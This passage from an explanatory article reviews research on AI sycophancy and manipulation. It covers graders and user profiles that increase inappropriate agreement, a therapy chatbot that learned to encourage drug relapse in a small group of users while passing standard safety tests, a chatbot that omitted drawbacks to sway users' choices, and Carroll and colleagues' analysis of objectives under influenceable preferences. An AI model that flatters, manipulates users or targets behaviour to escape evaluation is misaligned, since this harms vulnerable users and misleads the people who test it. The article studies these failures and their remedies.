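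Reinforcement learning can also exploit a weak preference, as it exploited the small error about joint speed in the reaching robot. The researchers did not train a model on these datasets, so they couldn't tell how much the preference would affect a model's behaviour. They suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data, so that training doesn't reward agreement when correction is needed.

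An AI grader can introduce sycophancy even if no user asks for it. The researchers selected 20 desirable values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour agreement. They had Claude Opus write grading criteria for each value and for its opposite. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. They then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps under each set of criteria. The model agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time under criteria that emphasised the values and 36.93% under the opposite criteria, a gap that grew throughout training. Randomly chosen values had mixed effects, so the remedy is to check how a grader's criteria define a value rather than to avoid any mention of empathy.

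Information about the user had the largest effect. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the combined increase was only 2.42 to 3.53 points.

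Nobody retrained these models on the profiles, so remembering a user can be enough to make a system more sycophantic towards that user. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. The same problem could affect methods such as RLHI, which put a description of the user into the prompt during training. If the description makes answers more agreeable and the user's ratings reward agreement, both push the model towards sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the profile when a task calls for factual correction. Their profiles were artificial and their questions invited sycophancy, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

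People may also reward agreement because they believe the AI is right. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) have registered a trial, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, that could separate the two explanations. Each participant answers 30 multiple-choice questions and rates an AI's answers before and after learning the truth. The researchers randomly vary whether the AI is right and whether it agrees with the participant. If people lower their ratings of agreeable but wrong answers once they know the truth, developers could reduce sycophancy by collecting ratings later, but this won't help if the ratings stay high.

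### Learning whom to manipulate

A system that has information about its users can treat them differently according to how they give feedback. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot on conversations with simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. Some users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior, and the others preferred sensible advice. The users' descriptions contained hints about which group they belonged to. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and still gave the rest appropriate advice.

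This is personalisation working as designed, because no single way of answering could earn the highest rating from both groups. It is also difficult to detect. If the chatbot behaves badly with only 2% of users, a test with 100 randomly chosen users would include about two of them, and a test without any user descriptions might include none. When such users made up 2% of those in training, the chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

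Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, although it improved scores on standard tests. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better for the therapy chatbot than for the booking assistant, but did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers recommend inspecting a model's answers to the users it trained on, because other tests may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour.

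The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward harmful encouragement, so the experiments don't measure how many real people would do the same. They do show that a developer can't rely on such people being rare. The results held for larger models of the time, up to 27 billion parameters.

In a third task, undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave the chatbot better ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows how a chatbot could raise its ratings by changing what users decide to do, while leaving them sincerely satisfied.

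### Which of a person's preferences should count?

If satisfaction can result from influence, a developer has to decide whose satisfaction to pursue. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, so the assistant cannot respect the wishes of both the earlier Alice and the present one.

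Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases by letting the reward depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so showing them is worth −100 to him. Seeing them makes him a believer, and from then on each one is worth 100. We can set the value of doing nothing to 0 to simplify the arithmetic.

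Suppose the AI shows Bob a conspiracy theory at each of three steps. If we score each step by Bob's preferences at the start of that step, the total reward is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. By this measure, the system should convert him, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial dislike. The total is −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his final ones. The facts are the same in all three calculations, so more accurate feedback wouldn't settle which total to use.

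Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | How it judges the AI's actions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By their preferences at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the AI influenced them |
| Initial reward | By their preferences at the start | Can hold people to views they have outgrown |
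| Natural shifts | By the preferences they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, as long as the AI doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the AI little it can do |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step at a time | Ignores delayed harm and limits what the AI can achieve |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that someone has chosen as correct | Requires someone to make that choice |
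| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have | May permit only doing nothing |

Standard RLHF for language models is closest to the final and myopic objectives. People judge an answer after reading it, so the answer may have influenced their judgement. Thumbs-up ratings and the labels people gave after talking to IRDA have the same weakness.

Fixing the reward in advance may remove the system's incentive to change a person's mind, but it can also give the system an incentive to keep that person's mind from changing. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his reward, the system will try to keep him a believer, even if he later begins to doubt them. The system can also change people while pursuing what they originally wanted. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would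 hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original preferences will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he is.

Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining doesn't necessarily solve this. Once Bob believes conspiracy theories, he will tell the system that he likes them, and a reward model that learns from his latest feedback will be accurate about his current preferences. Interactive learning relies on users to object to the system's mistakes, so it fails if a mistake changes what they would object to.

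Another idea is to limit how far ahead the system plans, though no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A system that considers only the next step or two won't convert Bob, because the benefit comes later. But it may show people clickbait, which raises their interest immediately and reduces their trust over time. A system that plans further ahead could account for that loss of trust, but it would also have time for slower kinds of manipulation.

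ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight objectives. It permits a policy only if every version of the person that could result would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This allows helpful influence, such as teaching, if the person would approve of it both before and after. In Bob's case, the original Bob rejects any policy that shows him conspiracy theories, so the AI's only option is to do nothing.

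Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers can either restrict a system to help that every version of the person would accept, which makes it much less useful, or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate and risk being wrong. Their analysis uses small examples and assumes that the system starts with an accurate model of how people's preferences will change. Real systems would have to learn this too, so the practical problem is harder.

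In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies offer an optional mode trained for later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal, instead of approval of the next reply. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out instructions, think with them or challenge them. The assistant would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and users could overrule it.

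Later outcomes are harder to learn from, because they are rare, noisy and have many causes besides the assistant's advice. They also have the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe, since the assistant may have changed the person who reports no regret. Letting users choose a role gives their earlier preferences some authority, but their present preferences still decide, because users can overrule the assistant. Under these rules, the assistant could remind Alice why she wanted to avoid fast food, but it would have to place the order if she insisted.
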